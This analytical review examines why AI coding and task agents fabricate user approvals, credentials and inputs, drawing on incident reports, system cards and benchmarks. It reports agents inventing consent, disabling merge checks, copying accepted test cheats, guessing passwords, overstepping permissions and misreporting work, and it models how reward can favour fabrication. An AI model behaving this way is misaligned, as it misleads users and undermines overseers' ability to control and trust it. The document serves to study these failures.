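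Anyone who checks a log this way needs a record of what came from the keyboard, because the user role label doesn't show that a person typed an entry. *F 002 claude user role is not human* (2026), one developer's analysis of a Claude Code history, found that 86.7% of the entries with the user role were not plausibly typed by a person. They were mostly tool results and text that Claude Code had inserted.

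In the March case, the invented approval appeared on the user's screen with the bullet that Claude Code puts before the agent's output, while the user's protest had the symbol for typed input. The harness was evidently not displaying the approval as typed input, which suggests that the model wrote it.

Harnesses do make mistakes of the kind Dwyer suspected. In a bug report for another agent, teknium1 quotes code that runs when the software shortens a long conversation. The code adds a notice that lists the files the agent has already read and tells it to proceed "with writing, editing, or responding", then labels the notice as a user message. The agent therefore receives an instruction its user never gave, even if the model makes no mistake.

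The best-documented case involves both faults. In May 2026 a user of the code editor Cursor, running Opus 4.7, reported in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* that the agent had offered options and then received the answer "I choose B" in Chinese, which the user had not sent. The message had a timestamp and the tags that Cursor puts around real user messages. Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. The editor was sending the model a message that its last response had been interrupted and that it should continue, even when the response was complete. The model was also copying the tags from its prompt into its output, where they could be mistaken for a user's message. Staff later said that the false interruptions had become much less common, but that they were still tracking the fake user messages.

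Anthropic has come closest to an explanation in two entries in Claude Code's release notes. In June 2026, it fixed a harness bug that caused messages from scheduled tasks and other programs to be "treated as keyboard input". It said these messages could no longer approve a pending action in auto mode, in which the agent works with fewer permission prompts. In July, Anthropic added a line to the notices about background tasks telling the model that nobody has typed anything, so that it would not act on "fabricated in-transcript approvals".

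The July change closely fits the March case, in which a background notice came just before the invented approval. It also suggests that the model was writing the approvals, since telling a model that nobody has replied would not fix a mislabelled message. Anthropic gave no figures for how often this had happened or how well the change works. According to *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026), other updates from the same period meant that messages from other sessions no longer counted as the user's approval, nor did messages from a main agent to its helpers.

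Part of the problem was that harnesses had few ways to label a notice. AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* explains that developers could previously give system instructions, which carry the operator's authority, only at the start of a conversation. Opus 4.8 and later models also accept them partway through. With earlier models, a harness would often have reported a finished job in a user message, which Claude treats as coming from the end user. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* now recommends the system role for such notices and warns developers never to put a notice in the same block as the user's words.

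Better labels have also led to the opposite error, in which models distrust legitimate messages. Anthropic says that Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may ignore a system message placed right after a tool result, because it trained them to distrust instructions that arrive with tool output. In July, Anthropic fixed false warnings in Claude Code, which had been mistaking harmless updates from its own software for planted instructions.

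The model probably writes most of the invented replies, often after the harness calls it when it should be waiting for a person. But an agent that carries on after an unanswered question hasn't necessarily invented an answer. In July 2026 Thariq, an engineer on the Claude Code team, apologized for changing the tool that asks users questions. He had made the change because unanswered questions were holding up long jobs. He wrote that he had not meant the tool as a safety gate, but that some users had come to rely on it as one. Others replied that Claude Code had treated a mouse click meant only to select the window as their answer. In the log, a timeout or a stray click should look quite different from a "yes" that the model wrote.

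### An invented instruction after cancelled tool calls

Claude Code can run several tool calls at once. When one fails, the harness may cancel the rest, and their results come back empty or marked as cancelled. Issue 63538 in Claude Code's public bug tracker reports that the model then made up the missing output "and even a user instruction". *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), an independent guide, describes this issue and several related ones. Its author sells a handbook on such failures and has an interest in making them look common. Issue 63538 had 15 reactions from users by early June, which is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs.

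The invented output looks like ordinary gap filling after a tool fails. The invented instruction is harder to explain that way, because a missing test result leaves no obvious space for a user's words. One possible link is that Claude receives tool results inside messages with the user role, so an empty result leaves a gap where a user's words could also go. If so, the model first fills the gap and then mistakes what it wrote for the user's instruction, and the two explanations describe successive steps of one failure.

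According to the guide, users found that the fabrications stopped or became much rarer when they went back to Opus 4.7. Switching back may help with invented tool output, but Young and the Cursor user both saw invented user messages with Opus 4.7.

More reasoning might also help. In April 2026 Boris Cherny of Anthropic, posting as bcherny, reviewed five transcripts in which Claude had made up details such as a version number. The model had done no reasoning in the turns where it made up those details, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. The same comparison for invented user messages would show whether they also appear mainly when the model answers without reasoning.

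### A decision credited to Philip Ward

Most invented replies last only as long as the conversation, unless the agent writes them down. In the March case, the agent was about to record the invented setting in CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads in later sessions.

In *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, Philip Ward (2026) describes running a group of agents at work that share a store of documents, so that each new agent can learn what earlier ones did. While reading one agent's reasoning as it worked, he saw a line very close to "Phil decided I need to do it this way." He had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. He stopped the agent, which could not say where the decision had come from. An earlier agent had put it in a shared document without recording its own part in it. Ward says this has happened a few times, and that he can't know how often he has missed it.

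The later agent fabricated nothing. It found the decision in a real file returned by a real tool, so for that agent the decision was a supported value. A harness with perfect role labels wouldn't have caught the error, because the file would be correctly labeled as tool output even though the sentence stating the decision was false.

Ward thinks his name made the error worse. His agents might challenge an outdated or mistaken note, but they stop questioning one that says a human made the decision. He suspects such notes come from the way agents describe shared work, with phrases like "we decided" and "you approved". He calls the original note a hallucination but doesn't describe tracing it to the session that produced it. The earlier agent may have misread something he said, or credited him with a choice another agent made.

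### Whether invented messages lean toward permission

If agents invented permissions much more often than refusals, that would suggest something other than simple confusion. Several of the invented messages did tell the agent to go ahead and deploy, tear down a server or commit. But Dwyer's agent also told itself to stop searching for flights, and the Cursor user's agent invented a choice between options. The blogger therealjhuber describes an invention that made Claude more cautious. Claude reported finding a planted instruction that did not exist, said it had not run it, and asked how to proceed.

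These cases can't show how often each kind occurs, because people report what alarms them. As Dwyer suggests, users may notice the problem only when the agent "gives itself permission to do something bad", and few would report an agent that invented a "no thanks" and stopped.

Even in an unbiased sample, a high share of approvals among invented replies would be weak evidence that the model leans toward permission, because real users mostly say yes too. If users approve nine out of ten requests to commit finished work, a model that simply predicts the user's next message would invent an approval nine times out of ten. To show a leaning, researchers would have to find that invented replies are approvals more often than real users' replies to the same questions.

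A commenter on Young's report raised a more serious worry. Developers train models to follow instructions and to succeed at tasks, and these aims conflict when the easiest way to succeed breaks a rule. If a model invents a user message that lets it skip a test, it can break the rule without disobeying anyone, at least by its own reading of the conversation. The commenter compared this to inoculation prompting, a training method in which developers tell the model that a bad shortcut is allowed, so that taking it doesn't teach the model to misbehave more widely. Another commenter described the model's invention of permission as something like motivated reasoning, but more mechanical.

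The evidence for this is thin so far. If the worry is right, invented permissions should cluster where a rule blocks the agent. In most of the known cases, the agent was only waiting for an answer, and Dwyer's agent had no need to publish anything because he had asked only for a preview and a list of errors. But training could produce the pattern without the model planning it. If invented approvals let an agent finish more tasks, and training rewards finished tasks, the habit could grow stronger.

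Agents respond differently when users object. Dwyer's agent insisted that the message was his. In the March case, the user wrote "I didn't type that", and the agent replied that the message had "appeared as if it came from you but wasn't yours". It said that it would disregard the message and had changed nothing. One objection was enough to cancel the invented permission, which is reassuring in practice. But the reply doesn't show that the agent knew all along who had written the message. The user had just said that they hadn't typed it, and the agent still didn't say that it had written the message itself.

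An agent may also have little evidence to draw on when a user asks who wrote a line. A post in the same forum feed as Young's points out that many reasoning models lose their earlier reasoning once a new user message arrives, and informal tests suggested that Claude Code discards it too. The agent then has to work out who wrote the line from the visible text, which sounds like the user. In therealjhuber's case, the agent could also check files. When asked whether the planted instruction was real, it searched the files where it had supposedly found the instruction, got no matches, and said it had made the whole thing up.

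## The view that agents game the check

The shop's software accepts APR followed by any six digits. On the gaming view, the agent writes APR604182 because an invented reference passes this check. The agent may notice during the task that the check is weak and exploit it, or training may have rewarded invented values so often that inventing them became a habit. On the gap-filling view, the weakness of the check doesn't explain the invented reference, because the model would complete the field the same way if nobody ever looked at it.

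An agent games a check only if its behavior responds to the check or to the reward, so a false value that passes is not enough to show gaming. An agent that exploits a weak check should invent fewer references once it knows that the shop looks up every one. An agent with a trained habit might keep inventing them even then, but it should have the habit only if its training rewarded inventing references.

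### What an invented approval can earn

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many practice tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the score depends on whether the refund goes through, and the check accepts any well-formed reference, an invented reference scores as well as a real one, while asking for the reference scores nothing unless somebody answers.

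A calculation with made-up numbers shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a completed refund scores 1 and an unfinished one scores 0, so stopping scores 0. When the agent asks for approval, a simulated supervisor grants it in 30% of the practice tasks, so asking scores 0.3 on average. An invented reference scores −1 if the scorer catches it and 1 otherwise. If the scorer catches a share *d* of invented references, inventing one scores (1 − *d*) × 1 + *d* × (−1) = 1 − 2*d* on average.

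| What the agent does | Average score if the scorer catches 5% of inventions | Average score if it catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Invents an approval | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| Asks for approval | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Stops | 0 | 0 |

Once the scorer catches more than 35% of invented approvals, an agent with a supervisor scores higher by asking than by inventing an approval. Stopping scores higher than inventing only when the scorer catches more than 50%, so between those two rates an agent with nobody to ask still scores higher by inventing an approval.

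The share of invented references that a check catches depends on the kind of check. A format check catches none that are well formed, so inventing one scores the full 1. A lookup catches nearly all invented references, so inventing one scores almost −1. A company that trains its agent against a format check alone therefore fully rewards it for inventing approvals.

The penalty for inventing also matters. If a caught invention scores 0, like an unfinished refund, asking beats inventing only when the scorer catches more than 70% of inventions, and stopping can at best tie with inventing. The developer can also reward honesty by scoring a stop 0.5 in tasks where approval is unavailable. Stopping then beats inventing in those tasks at any catch rate above 25%. But giving 0.5 for every stop would teach the agent to give up when it could have asked.

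The agent doesn't need to do this calculation, or even have any notion of a check, because training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. But training can reward invented references only after the agent has produced some, so a habit of gaming the check could begin as gap filling that happened to score well.

The calculation assumes that the developer rewards only completion. Real developers also train their models to be honest, and outsiders can't see the combined effect of the two kinds of training. So the argument shows that a developer could produce this habit by accident, but showing that any developer has would require evidence from actual training.

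### Practice tasks that rewarded guessing

Some of that evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The model's training included practice tasks in which it operated a computer through the screen. A small fraction of these tasks opened on a login page, but the prompt gave no username or password, which encouraged the model to guess common ones. An agent that guesses wrong at a login page can usually try again, so this resembles the version of the calculation without a penalty.

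Anthropic then tested its models on other computer tasks that had not shown this fault in training, again without supplying credentials. Every Claude model tried to guess the credentials in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 took more drastic steps in about 20% of its attempts. Anthropic concludes that the habit had spread from the faulty tasks to new ones. That is plausible, but Anthropic reports no comparison with a model trained without the faulty tasks, and a model might also guess a password because the page has a box for one. The result is the closest to a public count of invented credentials, although typing a guessed password into a login page is different from telling a shop that a supervisor has approved a refund.

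When Anthropic audited all its computer-use tasks, it found that around half either rewarded cheating or left an accessible way to cheat. It temporarily removed these tasks from future training and added tasks that discourage cheating. It had checked new tasks for such faults before using them, but the older models it used for this weren't capable enough to find them. A test that older models can't cheat on may still have a flaw that a newer model finds, and training will then reward the newer model for exploiting it.

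Anthropic also ran automated classifiers over the practice attempts. One, built to flag only clear cases, found Mythos 5.1 using or searching for credentials it should not have in 0.43% of all attempts, including some that the model abandoned. It found no cases on a fixed set of older tasks. So the behavior depends heavily on the task, but tasks differ both in the opportunities they offer and in what they reward.

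Another classifier looked for attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task. It flagged roughly 20% to 28% of each recent model's attempts on one group of tasks. Mythos 5.1 earned a reward this way in only about 0.06% of attempts on a large family of coding tasks. The two figures cover different sets of tasks, so they don't give a success rate, but Anthropic reports that cheating attempts are far more common than rewarded cheating. This fits poorly with a simple version of the gaming view, in which agents cheat as often as cheating is rewarded. But even rare rewards could sustain the behavior if failed attempts aren't penalized.

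Early in reinforcement learning, the model also mentioned a grader in its reasoning in most of the longer coding attempts, even though the instructions had not. The rate of these mentions hardly rose during this stage of training. Thinking about graders puts an agent in a good position to game them, but Anthropic believes that in most of these cases the model did not exploit the scoring.

*Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) provides more direct evidence that reward can create such a habit. Che and Wu used reinforcement learning to train models that could see a measure of their own payoff, such as a balance or a score. The models learned to pursue the displayed payoff at the expense of the real task, even in kinds of task outside their training. The gaming view requires this kind of transfer from rewarded behavior to new settings. But a refund agent at work usually sees no score. The closest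 thing it sees is a successful tool call, and Che and Wu's result doesn't settle whether agents learn to pursue that in the same way.

### False approvals in real use

If training does produce this habit, it should show up when people use agents for ordinary work. The best count comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which the research organization Transluce published in August 2026. It covers 8,600 sessions with coding agents, some from SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions, and the rest from Transluce's own work.

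Transluce had a judge model, Claude Opus 5, search the transcripts for two behaviors. Monitor evasion meant weakening or skipping a check on the agent's work without the user's permission, and overselling meant giving the user a better picture of the work than the transcript supports. A case counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences. To reduce false alarms, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best case against each severe finding, and the researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the judge's instructions.

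| Behavior | SWE-chat sessions, all cases | SWE-chat, severe cases | Transluce's sessions, all cases | Transluce's sessions, severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The severe cases include agents that falsely claimed approval from review agents, which are other models assigned to check their work, and agents that fabricated human approvals. Transluce doesn't count either kind separately, and its totals also cover different failures, such as disabling tests or reporting unfinished work as done.

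The rates are hard to generalize to other settings. Many coding sessions include no review for an agent to evade, so the rate among agents that did face a check must be higher than 1.9%. One user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit rules about code review. Agents in those sessions broke several of the rules, for example by writing log entries that only independent agents were supposed to write. About four fifths of the SWE-chat sessions used Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced.

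In at least one case, an agent responded to a check. Merging its code into a project's main version required a reviewer's approval and a passing automated test. The agent removed these two requirements, merged the code and then restored the requirements, leaving the project's other protections in place. It didn't invent any input, but it chose which protections to remove based on what was blocking the merge.

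Another severe case looks quite different. A user had started a planning process in which the agent was supposed to ask questions and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken, and sixteen times it reported that the user had answered but returned no answer. Each time, the agent named a specific choice the user had supposedly made. It then saved these decisions to a file. The user wrote back, confused about "where the answers actually came from", and the agent admitted that it had made up all the decisions.

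These decisions were fabricated inputs, because later agents would have treated them as the user's instructions. But gap filling explains them at least as well as gaming. The tool reported success but returned nothing usable, the kind of failure that led Gemini to make up answers in Sethi and colleagues' experiment. Transluce counts the case as severe because the agent had no basis for what it wrote, whatever it believed. That is a sensible way to measure harm, but it means the totals can't show how many cases were gaming and how many were gap filling.

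Anthropic found cases closer to the refund example while monitoring its own use of its models, including test runs. In fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses by the model), it found Fable 5.1 working around a restriction to reach some version of a goal the user had set. Sometimes the model overstated what the user had authorized. In one case, an action required the user's explicit approval, and the model claimed an approval the user had never given. Another safeguard blocked some of the other attempts.

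One of these cases offers fairly strong evidence that the model was responding to the check. The model wrote in its reasoning that an earlier request had failed because it lacked the user's consent, and then exaggerated the user's part in the request. An agent merely filling a blank would have had no reason to think about why the first request failed. Still, this is one case, and eagerness to finish could also explain it, since Anthropic describes the model's aim as completing the user's task.

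The same monitoring found an invented human response with no obvious benefit to the model. The model was counting consecutive alerts that no person had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had praised it, and it reset the count. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that the reset helped the model finish anything, and Anthropic lists the case as erratic behavior. An investigator who saw only that the model had invented a reply could easily have mistaken it for gaming.

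The 0.01% figure doesn't measure how often the model invents an approval when a tool requires one, because most completions presumably involve no such requirement. Anthropic's other tests had mixed results. They found signs inside the model of knowing fabrication, but the model hallucinated fewer inputs than earlier models did in the behavioral audit.

METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, covers a wider range of companies in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent combined overreach with deception. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and deception by the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence. In five incidents, the agent's steps could have fooled the user even on closer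 review.

METR took 18 of the incidents from its own tests of what models can do. It had found more than 100 cheating solutions in those tests and kept the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 incidents came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. The last two reached METR anonymously and may have come from more than one company. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehavior and relied on companies to report what they had found.

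The catalogue therefore can't show how common such incidents are, or which company's models are worst. A company that publishes more about its models' failures will have more entries. It's also unclear how many of the 25 incidents involve an invented approval or credential, since an agent can overreach and deceive without making up either, and METR's two scores don't record whether it did.

METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish, or to appear to finish. The gaming view predicts this, because a harder task lowers the chance that honest work will earn the reward. But an agent that badly wants to give the user a finished task would behave the same way. METR's catalogue documents serious behavior, but it has no matching set of easy tasks for comparison, so it doesn't show what the behavior responds to.

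### Telling agents what the check accepts

A better experiment would vary what agents know about a check while keeping the task the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and allowed agents to write "ABORT" and explain why the task couldn't be completed. An agent could still cheat, usually by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

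Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then added a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted, and 30 of 68 lone agents (44%) cheated. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents (6%) cheated when they worked in teams and had no earlier work to look at. The added sentence only told the agents what the check would accept. It didn't lift the rule against cheating or show them how to cheat.

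This is the clearest evidence for the gaming view. Gap filling doesn't explain the jump, since the problem, the faulty test and the honest exit stayed the same. Role confusion doesn't explain it either, because the sentence really was in the instructions. The agents may have read the sentence as a hint that the rule didn't matter much. That would make their cheating less defiant, but they would still be responding to the check.

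In the study, 94% of agents cheated when they could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This difference needs careful interpretation, because an agent that sees an accepted cheat learns both that cheating gets through and how to do it. The agent might copy the code simply because it was the only example that passed.

Vaid separated the effect of acceptance from the effect of the example by showing agents a record of the same cheat with different labels. Agents copied the cheat far more often when it was labeled accepted than when it was labeled rejected or had no label. In one comparison, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the agent responsible, the share fell to 68%. Acceptance mattered, but so did the example, since most agents copied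 the cheat even after learning that it had led to a penalty.

A further experiment replaced the automatic labels with the decisions of an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. An agent that weighed its chances as the reward calculation assumes would have taken the rejections as a warning. These agents seem to have copied the method despite evidence that it no longer worked. This is discouraging for a company that hopes better detection will stop agents from inventing approvals, because they may keep trying after the check has improved.

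Seeing honest teammates fail also led some agents to cheat, even when they had no cheat to copy. When the record showed six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, agents cheated in 14% of cases, compared with none when the record was empty. This effect is smaller than that of seeing an accepted cheat.

Warnings from other agents also had less effect when agents could see that the check had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, an honest agent posted a message that named the faulty test and restated the rule. After this warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted. Telling an agent in its instructions never to invent approvals may likewise do little good if the agent can see that invented approvals are accepted.

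Vaid shows that agents respond to a check, but not that reward taught them to do so. The agents had already finished training, and the experiments gave them no reward to learn from. Whatever made them follow the check's verdict over the stated rule came from earlier training, which Vaid didn't examine. Che and Wu show that reward can make a model pursue a visible payoff, but they used different models and tasks.

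The response also varies between models. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1, but from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain the variation. The ranking of companies may not hold elsewhere, though, since Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Still, the Opus 5.5 result shows that a capable agent can recognize a faulty check, see others benefit from exploiting it, and report the fault rather than cheat.

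All of these experiments used programming problems, and inventing an approval may differ from cheating on a coding test. It is easier, since making up six digits takes no skill, while code that cheats has to run and return the specific wrong answer the test accepts. But an agent that invents an approval makes a false claim about what a person decided, and its training may have made it more reluctant to do that than to write code around a bad test.

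The refund tool resembles Vaid's set-up in one respect. Its schema includes the pattern for a reference, which gives the agent a fair idea of what the software will accept. If the pattern works like Vaid's added sentence, it could encourage a less honest agent to make up a reference, as well as helping an honest agent enter a real one correctly. No known public experiment has tested this. A simple test would be to give one group of agents the pattern and tell another group only that the shop looks up each reference.

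## The view that agents invent what is missing to please the user by finishing

On this view, the refund agent writes "true" and APR604182 because the customer wants the money now and asking a question would delay the refund. The agent may correctly distinguish who said what, and how the shop checks the reference may not affect what it writes.

### From agreeing with users to finishing for them

Researchers first studied sycophancy in language models as agreement with the user. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which Perez and colleagues gave a model a short biography of a user and then asked it a political question. The user hadn't given an opinion on gun control, but when the user was a Democrat, the model tended to support it, which such a user would probably like to hear.

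An agent that is sycophantic toward completion makes a similar guess about what the user wants. The customer never tells the agent to skip the supervisor, but the request makes it obvious that they want the refund completed. The guess can easily be wrong, since few people would, on reflection, want a refund that the shop may later reverse as fraudulent.

Findings about models agreeing with users may not apply to agents inventing missing inputs. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviors they study by whether the model favors the user's views or flatters the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or subtly. The most studied behavior, covered in 44 of the papers, is abandoning a correct answer for the user's wrong one. None of the categories covers taking an action without permission. The review also cites evidence that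 agreement and praise are separable inside a model, so researchers can reduce either without reducing the other. A developer who trains a model to stop agreeing with users' mistakes therefore can't assume it will also stop inventing approvals.

Agents may be more sycophantic than chatbots. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that extra turns, feedback and chances to reconsider made six models more sycophantic. The increase was about the same for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The paper predicts a larger effect in full agents with tools and memory, but it didn't test any.

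Developers have described related behavior in their own agents. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* uses "overeagerness" for surprising or reckless steps that go beyond what a user would expect, taken in pursuit of the user's own goal. One example comes from an OpenAI report on GPT-5.6 Sol, in which a user asked the model only to keep a job alive. When the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart it.

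### Pleasing the user and earning a reward

An agent that games a check aims at whatever earns a reward, while an agent that wants to please aims at what the user seems to want. The two can look identical if the reward came from human ratings. Suppose that in practice conversations one agent invents the approval it needs to issue a refund, while another asks a question. Raters who see only the refund and the question may prefer the first agent, and training then rewards the model for both inventing the approval and pleasing the customer.

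Ye and colleagues note that most recent research explains sycophancy this way, as a habit models learn from human feedback. They also cite a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues that treats sycophancy as a form of specification gaming. In that study, models that had learned to seek approval in simple conversations went on to seek reward in more strategic ways, and standard harmlessness training didn't reliably prevent this. If that is right, the eager refund agent is a special case of the gaming agent.

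The early evidence was less clear. *AI Deception* reports that larger models were more sycophantic than smaller ones, but that more reinforcement learning did not make models more sycophantic. It suggests that sycophancy may be a sophisticated kind of imitation, in which case a model could learn to please people without being rewarded for it. That evidence comes from 2022 models, and developers now train agents with much more reinforcement learning.

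Even if pleasing and gaming have the same origin, they can lead to different behavior once the user says that they don't want the task finished at any cost. In one such case from the continuation audits, agents needed to edit a file that the system reported was read-only, and some got around the protection. When the user's standing instructions explicitly prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing it entirely, but Kimi K3 continued.

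An agent acting to please its user should stop when the user objects, so Kimi K3's persistence looks more like a trained habit than an attempt to please. Its developer, Moonshot, suspects that training on long tasks caused the model's "excessive proactiveness". The other two models stopped, but this is harder to interpret because any model that follows instructions would have done so, whatever had led it to bypass the protection.

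Kimi K3 also treated questions as orders about twice as often as the next model. If a user asked why some code was slow, for example, it might start changing the code. This is mild overeagerness, since the user might well have wanted the change but had not asked for it.

### Overstepping when the user is available to ask

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents exceed what a user has allowed. In their opening example, Emily asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails. The deleted emails were only promotions, so a test for harm would have found nothing wrong.

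Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, has 286 tasks, made up of 44 documented cases of this kind and 242 variations on them. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and one or more actions that go beyond it. Four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

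The software never blocked the unauthorized action, and the agent could always complete the task without it. The agent could contact a simulated user, played by another model. This user approved proposals within the task, refused the unauthorized action and answered questions about what it wanted, but never wrote first or volunteered a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether the agent had overstepped, and a person who independently labeled 100 runs agreed with its judgment on 97.

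| Runs | Share in which the agent overstepped |
|---|---|
| All 6,864 runs | 19.2% |
| Benign pressure (87 matched pairs of tasks) | 23.5% |
| Malicious instructions (the same 87 pairs) | 17.6% |
| Overstepping would cause direct harm (91 matched pairs) | 17.9% |
| Overstepping would cause no direct harm (the same 91 pairs) | 20.8% |
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
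| Agent consulted the user before completing the task | 14.0% |
| Agent did not | 21.6% |

The rate of overstepping ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. Both models completed about 95% of their tasks, so an agent can finish nearly all its tasks while overstepping less often than GLM 5.3 did.

The comparison between benign and malicious pressure shows that agents can misbehave without an attacker. In the malicious versions, planted text contained instructions to take the unauthorized action, or a forged document seemed to permit it. In the benign versions, the pressure came from ordinary circumstances, such as a vague instruction or an approved procedure that took more steps than a shortcut. One possible reason for the lower rate under malicious instructions is that developers train models to distrust planted text, while a tedious approval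 procedure contains nothing suspicious.

The shortcut cases resemble the refund case, in which asking for approval takes longer than making up a reference. But the benign category also includes outdated documentation and long inputs in which an important detail is easy to miss. An agent that oversteps for those reasons may be confused rather than trying to please the user, so the 23.5% doesn't measure how often agents overstep to please.

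Reasoning greatly reduced invented values in Tzanis and Klontzas's experiment, but more reasoning had almost no overall effect on overstepping. More reasoning lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 17.0% to 13.9% but raised it for Claude Sonnet 5 from 16.2% to 19.6%. This suggests that overstepping is often a different kind of failure from filling in a blank without thinking. However, Tzanis and Klontzas mostly compared reasoning with no reasoning, a bigger change than going from low effort to high.

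Agents consulted the user before completing the task in about a third of runs, and they overstepped less often in those runs. The association held after Zhang, Li and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and field of work. But they didn't assign agents to ask or not, so asking may not have caused the difference. A task whose limits are easy to notice might both prompt a question and make overstepping less likely. Zhang, Li and colleagues say studies with real people are needed before concluding that asking helps. Their simulated user always had time to reply and always refused the unauthorized action, while a real user might press "yes" without reading.

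In 313 runs, the agent both overstepped and asked the user a question. In 214 of those, it overstepped before asking anything. A refund agent that did this would send the money and then ask whether a supervisor had approved it.

AuthorizationBench measures overreach rather than fabrication. An agent that deletes Emily's emails has made no false statement, and the software didn't block unauthorized actions, so agents could carry them out without inventing an approval. Some of the agents that overstepped might have stopped if a form had required a supervisor's reference, but the results don show how many. They do show that current agents often act beyond their permission under ordinary conditions, even when they could have asked. The pressure that this view relies on is therefore plausible, but the results don't establish whether it leads agents to invent approvals.

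### Invented files and borrowed success

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to fabrication. A user asked an agent to return a cabinet bought on Amazon and forward the email with the return label to a friend. The forwarding failed because the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user that the forwarding had failed. Another wrote its own "return label" as a text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it to the friend and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent got the higher score for completing the task.

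The text file was a fabricated input because the agent gave it to the email tool as though it were the real label. Eagerness to finish explains this well, since the user wanted the friend to have a label and the agent produced something that looked like one. The higher score also shows how training on such a task could reward the habit, as the gaming explanation suggests.

AgentDecept contains 477 versions of everyday tasks in simulated apps, each with some pressure or obstacle added. The benchmark counts misleading reports to the user, so its rates don't measure invented inputs. Among the runs a judge model could decide, it found such reports in 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and none for Claude Opus 5. If eagerness to please causes these reports, that eagerness isn't an unavoidable result of making a model useful.

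The results don't show that the user's wishes are the main cause, however. Sycophancy is one of six kinds of pressure in the benchmark, which applies it by adding a preference or mistaken premise to the task. For most models, more of the deceptive runs involved orders from an apparent authority, such as a compliance notice, than involved sycophancy. Broken tools or files were another large source. So agents mislead users in many situations where the added pressure has nothing to do with pleasing them. The counts don't show which pressure is strongest, because the six categories differ in size.

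*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that recorded what was missing before they made it up. One agent searching for a drug's dose logged "Dose found: None", then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. In the most severe cases, agents wrote entire medical records or policy reports, saved them under the filenames the user had requested, and analyzed them as though they were downloads.

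Simple gap filling doesn't easily explain these cases, because Gemini reliably admitted failures that a tool stated outright, and "None" is nearly as explicit. Pressure to deliver something would give an agent a reason to continue anyway. But the researchers chose these ten examples to illustrate the behavior, so the examples can't show how often agents invent an answer after recording that they have none.

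The wording of an agent's instructions can add to this pressure. Sethi and colleagues compared the standard prompts of several agent frameworks and found the most dishonest answers under the prompt that most firmly demanded a final answer. The prompts also differed in other ways, and the demand came from the framework rather than the user. An agent may therefore invent an answer because its instructions leave little room for "I couldn't find it", even if it has no particular tendency to please the user.

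### Whether the user's word counts for more than a tool's

If agents act mainly to please the user, a mistaken claim should influence them more when it comes from the user than from software. Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025) compared the two sources in *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*. They added misleading sentences that pointed the agent toward the wrong function to 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use.

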